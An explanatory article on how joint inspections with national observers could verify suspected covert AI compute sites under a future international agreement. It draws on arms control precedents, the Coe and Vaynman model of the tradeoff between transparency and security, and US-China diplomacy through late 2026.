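# Joint inspections with national observers at suspected covert AI compute sites

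## What a covert compute site is and what a joint inspection would do there

In a joint inspection, outside inspectors and officials of the state that controls a suspected site enter together to check it, under rules both sides have accepted beforehand. Arms control treaties have used versions of this for decades. Under an agreement to limit large-scale artificial intelligence, a joint inspection would serve to settle disputes like the following. One state (the requesting state) comes to believe that a building in another state (the host state) holds 10,000 undeclared AI chips, and the host state replies that the building is a warehouse. The requesting state cannot prove its suspicion from outside, or can do so only by revealing how it got its information, and the host state's denial is not proof, so someone has to inspect the building.

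If the suspicion is right, the building is a covert compute site, meaning a place that the responsible state has not declared and that holds enough AI chips to matter under the agreement. "Compute" means computing power.

No agreement of this kind exists, and no known AI proposal describes joint inspection in full. Some of its parts are law under arms treaties, and others are suggestions in papers on AI governance. How these parts would fit together at a compute site is inference.

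### Chips, training runs and thresholds

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Analysts often convert newer or weaker chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, called H100-equivalents, so that they can add up a mixed stock. A data center is a building that houses, powers and cools such chips. During a training run, the chips pass data through a model and adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months. A developer needs thousands of chips, wired tightly together, to do this.

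A compute threshold can limit the number of operations in a single training run or the number of chips in one place. The 10,000-chip site in the example is small beside the largest commercial data centers, but its owner could use it to cross an existing legal threshold of the first kind in about a month. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. If the operators get 40 percent of that in practice, which is a reasonable guess, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The same site would take nine or ten months to reach a limit ten times higher.

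The main reason to limit chips rather than, say, dangerous models is that outsiders can count chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, points out that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to satisfy another party. Compute is easier to verify. Advanced AI requires it (the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade), and it takes up space and draws power. It is also hard to copy, unlike data or algorithms, and few companies make the most advanced AI chips, with TSMC alone making about 90 percent of them. The Board thinks outsiders could verify the amount of compute, its rough location and its division between training and other uses, either now or soon.

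All of that works best for chips whose location is known. In one model the Board describes, developers notify a government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access. A state that runs its own hidden site is its own provider and is very unlikely to report itself. The Board also mentions evasion by smuggling chips before anyone can secure them or by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

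An agreement would have to cover undeclared sites, because if inspectors could only visit places on a list, a state that meant to cheat would put its chips somewhere else. Even accurate inspections of the listed sites would then miss them. Honest parties would have to wonder whether others were cheating this way, and might start hedging with hidden sites of their own.

A hidden site is easier to inspect in one respect: the presence of the chips is already the violation, whereas at a declared data center the chips are legal and the hard question is what their owner does with them. In the 10,000-chip case, inspectors could settle the main point by establishing whether the building holds AI chips and about how many. They would not need to understand any model or even switch anything on. It would be much harder to find out whether somebody had already trained a model there or had moved the chips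 out the week before.

### Routine, permanent and challenge inspection

Routine inspections check the host's declared list of data centers and what they contain. Inspectors visit on a schedule or by random selection to see whether the list is accurate.

Permanent monitoring keeps inspectors or instruments at a site, so the site's location must already be known. Under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for years. For AI, the Board discusses tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips, which could remotely report energy use and patterns of communication, but not what the chips were computing. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with continuing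 access to training. The analyst Poe Zhao stressed in an interview with The Indian Express in September 2026 that this is a proposal and not current US regulation.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not, that takes place because a state suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request one. The building with the 10,000 chips would need this kind of inspection because it isn't on any list and has no meters.

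The terms "challenge" and "joint" are easy to confuse. "Challenge" refers to why the inspectors come and where they may go, while "joint" refers to who is present. A routine visit can also be joint, and in arms control it nearly always is, because hosts seldom let foreign inspectors walk around alone.

### Degrees of access

Once a state raises a suspicion, the host could answer it in several ways, which differ in how much the requesting state must still take on trust.

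| Form of access | Who decides where visitors go | What the requesting state must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own report | Nobody visits | Everything |
| A visit the host controls | The host | That the rooms off the route hold no chips |
| A joint inspection | The inspectors, within agreed rules and with host officials beside them | That the rules left no hiding place, and that nothing left before entry |
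| Unrestricted entry | The inspectors alone | That nothing left before entry |

A report from the state under suspicion adds nothing to its denial. The requesting state would learn the most from unrestricted entry, but few governments would agree to it, because a building without AI chips may still hold something secret but legal, such as an intelligence agency's servers or a weapons laboratory. The Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and thinks it is most acute where basic facts like location or computing capacity would reveal other strategic information.

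The third row is a compromise in which the host gives up control of the route and the requesting state gives up unrestricted access to the building. Rules of managed access let the host protect secrets during an inspection while still showing whether it complies. Officials might be allowed to cover a screen, for example, but not to refuse a look behind a wall large enough to hide server racks. These rules could range from letting host officials close any door they like, which would make a joint inspection a guided tour, to letting them close none, which would be close to unrestricted entry. Most of what matters about the arrangement depends on where in that range the negotiators settle.

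The term "national observer" covers two roles with opposing aims. The host observer is an official of the host state who accompanies the inspectors (treaties also use "escort" or "representative"). This official holds the inspectors to the agreed rules, protects secrets and, if the host is guilty, perhaps steers them away from the chips. The requesting-state observer comes from the accusing state and watches the inspection without being an inspector. This observer wants the team to keep looking, and may also want to learn things about the building unrelated to AI. Neither observer is neutral. The inspectorate, the international body that employs the inspectors and reports what they find, is the neutral party so far as there is one.

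Still, each observer can make the result harder to dismiss. If a host's own official watched inspectors count 10,000 chips, the host will have trouble claiming that they made the number up. If the inspection finds no violation, whether or not one exists, an accuser whose own observer was present will find it awkward to call the visit a sham. This reasoning assumes that both observers saw enough that their governments can't easily dispute the result.

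### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

None of the AI commitments that the United States and China have announced provides for on-site inspection. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not provide for it either and relies on governments' own reports and domestic oversight bodies.

Until this year the United States and China had agreed on very little about AI. They held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima agreement as their only concrete understanding on AI. It forecast a mix of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures over the next year or two rather than an arms control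 treaty, partly because neither government has an agency with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

The September 2026 summit in Washington fits that forecast. On 25 September the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The itemised list of outcomes in HK01's *習近平訪美 白宮公布特朗普成果清單 重申美中經貿、AI等合作* (2026) includes nothing on inspection. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would justify its use and what each side would tell the other. Paul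 Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told reporters for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. A channel like this belongs in the first row of the table above, because each state tells the other only what it chooses to.

HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this,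 and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump, who had long opposed regulating AI, told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on it, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or how they would apply.

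Two other efforts are under way, but neither is close to sending inspectors across a border. In the United States, leading AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they keep their promises, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). This is self-regulation by companies that have come forward. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the country's coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to win an international AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester next November. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the pact would take.

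### The claim that nobody could check

One argument behind these thin commitments is the one David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, made on Fox News in September, before the Washington summit. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to verify whether China honored any commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as reported in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), reversing Ronald Reagan's favorite line about Soviet arms treaties, "trust, but verify". If he is right, a limit on AI would restrict only the side that chose to comply.

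The Soviet comparison supports Sacks less than it seems to. For most of the Cold War, Moscow refused to admit foreign inspectors, and American officials had good reason to think on-site verification was unattainable. It became possible in the 1980s because the two sides negotiated it. However, a missile is large and has one purpose, while a rack of AI chips fits in a warehouse and can do entirely innocent work.

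The strength of the claim depends on the commitment. It looks right for the Shenzhen understanding, since no visit to a building could show whether an officer or a machine will make the decisions in a future war. It also has some force against schemes to build verification into the chips themselves. The Board reports that expert views on those range wildly, from tens of millions of dollars and two years of work to "total impossibility." Verifying a ban on undeclared chips requires much less. Sacks would be right about the building with the 10,000 chips only if inspectors could not get inside in time, or could not recognize what they saw there.

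## Why states bargain over inspectors' access

Inspectors could enter the building with the 10,000 chips only under rules the host state had already accepted, probably years before anyone suspected that building. A government that plans to cheat has reason to want weak rules. Governments that comply also resist strong ones, even though letting inspectors in looks like the easiest way for an honest state to clear its name.

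In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this resistance arises because access that shows compliance also exposes secrets. The UN's scientific advisers see the same tradeoff in AI. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A deal that needs inspectors is possible only if they can learn enough to reassure the other side before the exposure becomes too dangerous for the host.

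### The argument step by step

Arming is expensive, and rivals who both arm may end up roughly where they began, so both should prefer an agreement not to. Such agreements are rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can always prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side inspect. If states still refuse, inspection must have some drawback for them.

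The model has two states, one that could arm and one that watches it. Here, the first is the host state, the second is the requesting state, and arming means running a covert compute site. Without a deal, the host arms, and the requesting state either tolerates this or responds with sanctions, an arms race or a war. Under a deal, the host does not arm and in return gets better terms in whatever the two states are disputing. The host may be tempted to take those terms and arm in secret.

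The host will keep its word only if cheating is a bad bet. Leaving out a discount for delayed payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the requesting state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, which is also the most the host can lose by cheating. G is how much better off the host is if its cheating succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the host's expected loss when its cheating is revealed, which in the model also happens when the cheating succeeds, and the right side is its expected gain.

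In an invented example, S is 20, G is 50, k is 2 and λ is 20 percent. The right side is then 8, and a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter the host. If λ alone is changed to 40 percent, the right side is 18 and the required chance of detection rises to 83 percent, so it depends heavily on speed. A site that can pass a legal threshold in about a month leaves little time to catch it, so a limit on AI compute would probably need close monitoring.

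States do not need inspectors when they can see enough from outside through national technical means, such as their own satellites and signals intelligence. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did without inspectors because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of a new one. The same governments failed to limit air forces because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and outsiders could not easily tell which a factory was preparing to build.

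Where outside observation isn't enough, the host has to let inspectors in, which raises τ. If access revealed only whether the host was complying, the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and that monitoring would never need to be perfect. But inspectors also see things that can help the requesting state in a later conflict. Past some level of openness, the requesting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. The host foresees this and refuses to open that far.

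The requesting state needs a minimum level of access to be reassured, and the host can safely give only up to a maximum. If the minimum is below the maximum, negotiators can bargain over where inspectors may go and how much notice they must give. If it is above, bargaining over these details will not produce a deal.

A state may resist inspection even when it has no banned weapons to hide. In the early 1930s British officials opposed inspection partly because their stocks of war material were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it if it learned of the shortage. Saddam Hussein's Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its banned weapons, because he feared the inspectors would help his enemies overthrow him. A host might likewise refuse inspectors entry to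 a legal compute site to hide that half its computers don't work.

Coe and Vaynman find officials worrying about this tradeoff in Iraq, in interwar Europe and throughout the Cold War, settings that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. This is good evidence that the worry is common, but weaker evidence that it was decisive each time, since governments also had other reasons to refuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that two sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter. Vaynman's later work gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, her 2026 book argues that the uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible.

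### Where AI chips fall

Some technologies make the tradeoff worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate 24 weapons technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more that is unrelated to the inspection, because the technology is used alongside so much else. Records of agreement differ considerably between combinations of the two ratings.

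| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on intelligence or on limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, most space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Their ratings leave out components such as microprocessors, but they expect most of what they left out would land there, which is a bad sign for agreements on AI chips. They also caution that states have had little to gain from limiting such things, so the lack of agreements on them doesn't prove much.

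In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley places AI compute somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large cluster of chips is bulky and outsiders can observe it, like a silo, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

Whether chips fall in the dead zone depends on what the agreement forbids. Limits on how a declared data center uses its chips seem to fall there. A ban on undeclared chips is easier to check, because their presence alone is a violation. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could have made cheating obvious by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have done too much economic harm, but declaring chips is a far smaller burden than giving them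 up.

A ban on undeclared chips does not reduce integration, because the building may still hold an intelligence agency's files. This suggests that an undeclared compute site belongs in the same category as warships and aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to accept monitoring in this category if its timing, extent or location is limited, and a joint inspection is roughly that kind of monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can recognize a warship from a distance, while a hidden compute site may look like a warehouse until someone goes inside.

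The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also gives a fairly hopeful assessment of verifying agreements on data centers. One of the workable methods it outlines combines purpose-built hardware in each data center with a separate center that both sides have checked. It predicts severe political difficulties for detailed rules on mobile AI devices such as weapons. However, hardware inside declared data centers would not detect an undeclared one.

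### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. Each extra visit would give the visiting side more assurance but also another chance to spy.

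The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two states signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the most that Moscow would tolerate was less than the least that Washington would accept, so the two sides settled for a deal they could monitor without entering each other's territory. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the gap of four visits a year was only one of the obstacles to a full ban.

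An AI agreement could contain the same kind of quota. Suppose a host has thirty buildings that could hide chips and must accept three challenge inspections a year. If the requesting state chose at random, it would have a 10 percent chance of inspecting any given building in a year, well below either figure in the earlier example. A small quota can deter cheating only if the requesting state's intelligence has already narrowed the list.

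### The retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

American negotiators once asked for nearly unlimited access but later changed their minds. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles concerned small missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape satellites, so both sides needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman report that in the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of any missile-related facility. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study Soviet weapons that the treaty did not cover.

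US policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because the rules would also have applied to American sites, where Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Even outside experts who usually supported arms control disliked the idea of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

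In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for much less. It sought access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to cover up waste and incompetence, so inspection would be embarrassing but not dangerous.

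The chemical weapons talks moved in a similar direction. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft that would have obliged states to open suspected sites at very short notice, but by 1991 it had retreated to a weaker version. The convention that opened for signature in 1993 kept challenge inspections and let the host manage access inside the site. The convention is a closer precedent for a covert compute site than the missile compromise, because the latter relied on a sensor at a plant whose location was already known.

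A state that demands access abroad must be ready to grant it at home. Rules that American negotiators wrote for entering a suspicious warehouse in China would also apply to Chinese requests to enter buildings in Virginia, including some that belong to intelligence agencies. Both sides therefore tend to limit their demands to what each could accept as a host.

### What a host observer buys each side

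Neutral inspectors could avoid the tradeoff by reporting only whether the host complies. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would solve the problem in principle, but in practice both sides have to trust the inspectorate. The requesting state may fear that the inspectors will withhold evidence of cheating, and the host may fear that the requesting state has planted spies among them.

The host's observer partly addresses the second fear, though the reasoning here is inferred from the model, which doesn't include an observer. An official who walks beside the inspectors can hold them to the agreed route, object when an instrument points the wrong way, and record everything they photograph or measure. If something sensitive does get out, the host at least knows what it was. This makes admitting inspectors less risky, so the host can tolerate more access and the inspectors can enter a building that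 would otherwise stay closed to them.

Inspectors gain access by giving up some of their freedom to look around, and the arrangement is worth having only if they don't give up too much. In the case above, the requesting state needs an 83 percent chance of detection. Inspectors working alone might reach 95 percent, but the host will not admit them without its own officials. If they can still reach 88 percent with those officials beside them, both sides are better off than if the host refused entry. If the officials can stall and steer the inspectors until the chance falls to 60 percent, the host has given up very little and the requesting state has no good reason to feel reassured.

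An escort can't control what inspectors remember or work out afterwards. An experienced engineer who walks past a cooling plant can estimate how much computing it supports without writing anything down. An observer from the requesting state makes this problem worse, because the observer goes home to the rival government. A host could reasonably insist that the observer stay further from the equipment than the inspectors do.

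### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley asks for "filterability", meaning that monitoring should use both technology and institutions to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that states don't have to rely only on a promise that inspectors will ignore what doesn't concern them. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set size. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access when something looked wrong. He admits that it is conjecture whether any of this could work against a determined state.

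Filtering should be easier at a suspected covert site than at a declared data center, because inspectors would need only a rough count of chips, not the logs. A host observer who countersigns a short list of findings would already be a crude filter.

Better analysis poses a harder problem. Daley agrees that satellites, sensors and AI will let states verify more while intruding less, but he calls this "only half of the ledger", because the software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to draw conclusions from harmless-looking data. A series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failure could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with data on power use, hiring and satellite images, even a narrow report might show how fast a state could mobilize. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from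 the stored data years later with better tools.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets a state detect more with a given amount of access, but it also makes that access more dangerous to grant. It is uncertain which effect is larger. A single visit to a warehouse produces far less data than permanent monitoring, so the danger should be smaller, though it would grow as inspectors gathered chip counts and power ratings over several visits. Daley adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand still more access, which the other side then finds even more threatening.

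His argument depends on both states wanting some restraint. If a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with Coe and Vaynman's result that a strong temptation to cheat need not prevent a deal when monitoring exposes nothing. In their model, one side can compensate the other for its restraint with a better settlement of their disputes. It's not obvious what China or the United States could offer worth a permanent lead in AI.

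### What both countries might accept

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a more constructive view. The paper, by a dozen Chinese, American and European authors, was published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety. It argues that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments, and so widen what China and the United States can attempt together. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. One such claim would be "this building holds no undeclared AI chips" rather than "we develop AI responsibly".

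Shih and colleagues group the ways of checking such claims under oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treat these as complementary. This eases Daley's problem a little, since a state that can combine several kinds of evidence may need less from each. The problem remains, because an analyst can also combine evidence to uncover secrets. Shih and colleagues don't claim to have a finished arrangement, since the mechanisms differ in maturity and finding ones that both countries accept will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust, which matters because a host is unlikely to trust a filter that its rival designed alone.

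In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that Beijing sees an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge without outside verification. Dong proposes building verification before trust exists, as the superpowers did, and designing it jointly, without exposing trade secrets or the internal numbers that make up a model. The proposal mainly concerns tests of models and tamper-evident records of what they do. Applied to a suspected compute site, it would mean that both governments agreed on how to recognize and count chips before either had a particular building in mind.

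## Who belongs to the team and what each person may do

Two governments that agree on how to count AI chips must still agree on who will count them. Arms control treaties have used four main kinds of inspection team. None of these treaties covers computing, so the table below is an inference about how each kind of team would work at the building suspected of holding 10,000 chips.

| Team | Who would count the chips | Who would watch | Who would write the report |
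|---|---|---|---|
| An inspectorate with host observers | Staff of an international body | Host officials | The inspectorate |
| An inspectorate with host and requesting-state observers | Staff of an international body, none of them from either state | Host officials and an observer from the requesting state | The inspectorate |
| One party's inspectors, escorted by the other | Officials of the requesting state | Host officials | The requesting state's team, with a host signature |
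| An institution that both nations staff | Nationals of the requesting state who work for a joint agency | Host officials | The joint agency |

If the requesting state sends its own officials, it doesn't have to trust an inspectorate, but every other country must then choose between its word and the host's. Other countries can accept an inspectorate's report more easily, but the requesting state then has to rely on people it doesn't employ. The negotiators also have to settle what each person may do inside the site, because a host official who holds the camera has more power than one who only watches.

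### An inspectorate accompanied by host officials

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its older agreements mostly concern material that states have declared. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that most states have since adopted, widens access so that inspectors can also look for undeclared material. Inspectors visit places selectively and, under Article 4, are not supposed to verify everything "mechanistically or systematically". *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training page from the US national laboratory PNNL, reproduces the article.

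The IAEA's board approves each inspector, and a state has three months to reject one. If the state doesn't reply, the inspector may work there. Inspectors can look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. The state may send officials along, as long as the inspectors "shall not thereby be delayed or otherwise impeded in the exercise of their functions". The IAEA writes its own account of the visit and has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did.

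Under the U.S. Code, the IAEA's team and the American officials must both show their credentials to the building's owner, operator or occupant before they go in. A covert compute site could also belong to a company, so the host's side might consist of a government official and a site manager with different aims.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. The member has 30 days to reject anyone on the list and need not give a reason. It can also withdraw its acceptance later, and the withdrawal takes effect after 30 days. Once it has received notice of an inspection, however, it can't remove anyone from that team. Without this last rule, a host could dispute names to gain time to empty the building.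 If a state rejects so many people that too few remain, the OPCW's Director-General can take the matter to the Executive Council, a body of member states.

On site, the inspectors choose what to inspect. They may question any of the staff, read records they consider relevant and talk to their headquarters. The host does much of the physical work. Its representatives take the photographs the inspectors ask for, and the inspectors decide whether each picture shows what they wanted. The representatives also take samples while the inspectors watch, unless both sides agree that the inspectors may take them. Inspectors may not operate a plant, so if they need to see a machine running, they ask the site's representative to start it.

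In return, the host keeps a copy of every photograph and a portion of every sample. Its representatives may observe everything the inspectors do. They can check the team's equipment at the border and refuse any item the OPCW has not authenticated.

A host technician might pull a chip from a rack, an inspector would read its serial number, and each side would keep a photograph. The host would then find it hard to claim that the inspectors had brought the chip. It would also know that nobody had plugged a foreign device into its network.

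The inspectors write the final report. An inspector who disagrees with colleagues can attach a separate observation, and the host can attach its comments. Before the team leaves, its head signs a document of preliminary findings and the host's representative countersigns it. The countersignature only means that the representative has taken notice of the findings, so a host whose representative countersigned a count of 10,000 chips could still dispute it later.

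### Adding an observer from the requesting state

The requesting state and the inspected state both have a stake in what the team finds, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars nationals of either from the team in challenge inspections. The Director-General picks the members from inspectors specially designated for this work. The requesting state may instead send an observer, named in its request.

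The host can refuse the proposed observer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, it should accept the observer "as a rule", and the final report must record any refusal. Some states have written this choice into their own law. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Observer*, a section of one country's chemicals legislation, lets an observer accompany the inspectors unless a national board excludes the observer in writing. The observer may also be a citizen of a third country. This option could matter between the United States and China, since a host that would never admit an official from its rival might accept an engineer from a country it trusts.

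Inside the site, observers may make recommendations, which the inspectors follow as far as they see fit. Observers may enter only the places that the host opens to them, and the rules give them no right to take photographs or samples or to question staff. They have the same diplomatic immunities as the inspectors, except that the Chemical Weapons Convention's protection for samples and approved equipment does not extend to observers. That protection therefore would not cover a camera that an observer carried in or a chip that an observer carried out.

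However, the observer can tell the requesting state what the team has found before anyone writes a report. The inspectors must keep the observer informed of their findings throughout the visit, and the observer may contact that state's embassy at any time. This would worry the host of a secret but legal compute site, because the report may contain only information directly related to the Convention, whereas nobody filters the observer's phone calls. An AI agreement could restrict the inspectors' briefings to the chip count. The observer would then have less to reveal, but could also vouch for less of what the team found.

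Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW keeps control of the inspection report. The host receives a draft within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate confidential information. The OPCW has discretion over the host's proposed changes but adopts them where it can. The requesting state has no matching right to edit the draft, but both governments can submit their own assessments, which the Director-General passes on to all members. The report must also describe how much access and cooperation the host gave, so that readers can tell a thorough search from one in which the team saw three rooms out of forty.

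The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, has nearly the same rules. It bars nationals of the requesting state and the host from the team, and it lets the host refuse an observer, though the inspection report must mention the refusal. States that request an inspection together may send up to three observers between them. The treaty also gives inspectors the immunities of diplomats, so a host could not prosecute them for what they saw. States have rehearsed both sets of rules in exercises, but no state is publicly known to have used either in a real challenge.

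### One party's inspectors and the other's escorts

The United States and Russia inspected each other directly, without a separate inspectorate, under their treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START (1991) and New START (2010). Each government chose inspectors from its own officials, and the other could object to the list. An "in-country escort" from the host state accompanied the inspectors on site. At a suspected compute site in China, this would mean American officials counting chips with Chinese officials beside them, and vice versa in the United States.

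An annex to New START left the inspectors' movement and travel within the country to the escort's discretion. On its own, this would have let the escort decide what the inspectors saw, but other clauses set deadlines for bringing them to the site and specified what they could check there.

The START Treaty's procedure for covered objects shows how the two sides could share control. Under *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*, the escort chose where the inspectors stood, then removed part of the cover, or all of it if necessary. If the inspectors could confirm that the object was not subject to the treaty, they had to leave it alone. If they couldn't, they had the right to go on to further procedures, so the host could not end the inspection of an object by showing too little. The same rule would suit a shrouded row of cabinets in a warehouse, where a glimpse might be enough to show inspectors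 that the cabinets were refrigeration units.

The inspecting team reported what it found. Briefing slides from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee show the American and Russian team chiefs signing an inspection report and describe such reports as factual accounts of what occurred on site. Under New START, the two parties discussed disputes in a joint commission, and no outsider could rule on who was right.

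This arrangement also depends on relations between two governments. Russia closed its sites to New START inspections in August 2022. According to *New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2026), a factbox from the Russian state news agency TASS, Moscow blamed Western sanctions, saying that flight bans, visa problems and trouble with payments kept its inspectors out of the United States and gave Washington a one-sided advantage. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) connects the suspension to Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. During the suspension, no third party had the right to inspect the sites instead. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

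A state can also shut out an inspectorate, but it has fewer practical excuses. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years and to arrange standing clearance for inspection aircraft. An AI agreement between the United States and China could include the same provisions regardless of who employs the inspectors.

### Institutions that mix both nations

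In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had long been suspicious of each other's nuclear programs, set up a joint agency called ABACC to account for nuclear material in both countries. Each government proposes inspectors, and a commission with equal numbers from the two countries draws up the list. The agency's secretariat then sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. During a mission they answer to the agency, not to their own government, and the agency evaluates their reports. The IAEA also inspects, under a separate agreement with both countries and ABACC, and reaches its own conclusions.

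Under this arrangement, the people with the strongest motive to inspect thoroughly carry out the inspections, while a body that belongs equally to both sides issues the report. Many of the inspectors also have regular jobs in their own country's nuclear sector. An Argentine inspector who wastes the time of staff at a Brazilian plant can expect a Brazilian to inspect an Argentine plant soon afterwards, which probably discourages abuse.

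ABACC is an encouraging but limited precedent, because its regular work concerns facilities that Brazil and Argentina have declared, and it began after both had decided to end their rivalry. Its long run is therefore weak evidence that mixed teams can find something a host is trying to hide. If the commission of a joint US-Chinese agency split evenly over a suspicious building, it would also have no neutral member to break the tie, unless an outside body like the IAEA took part.

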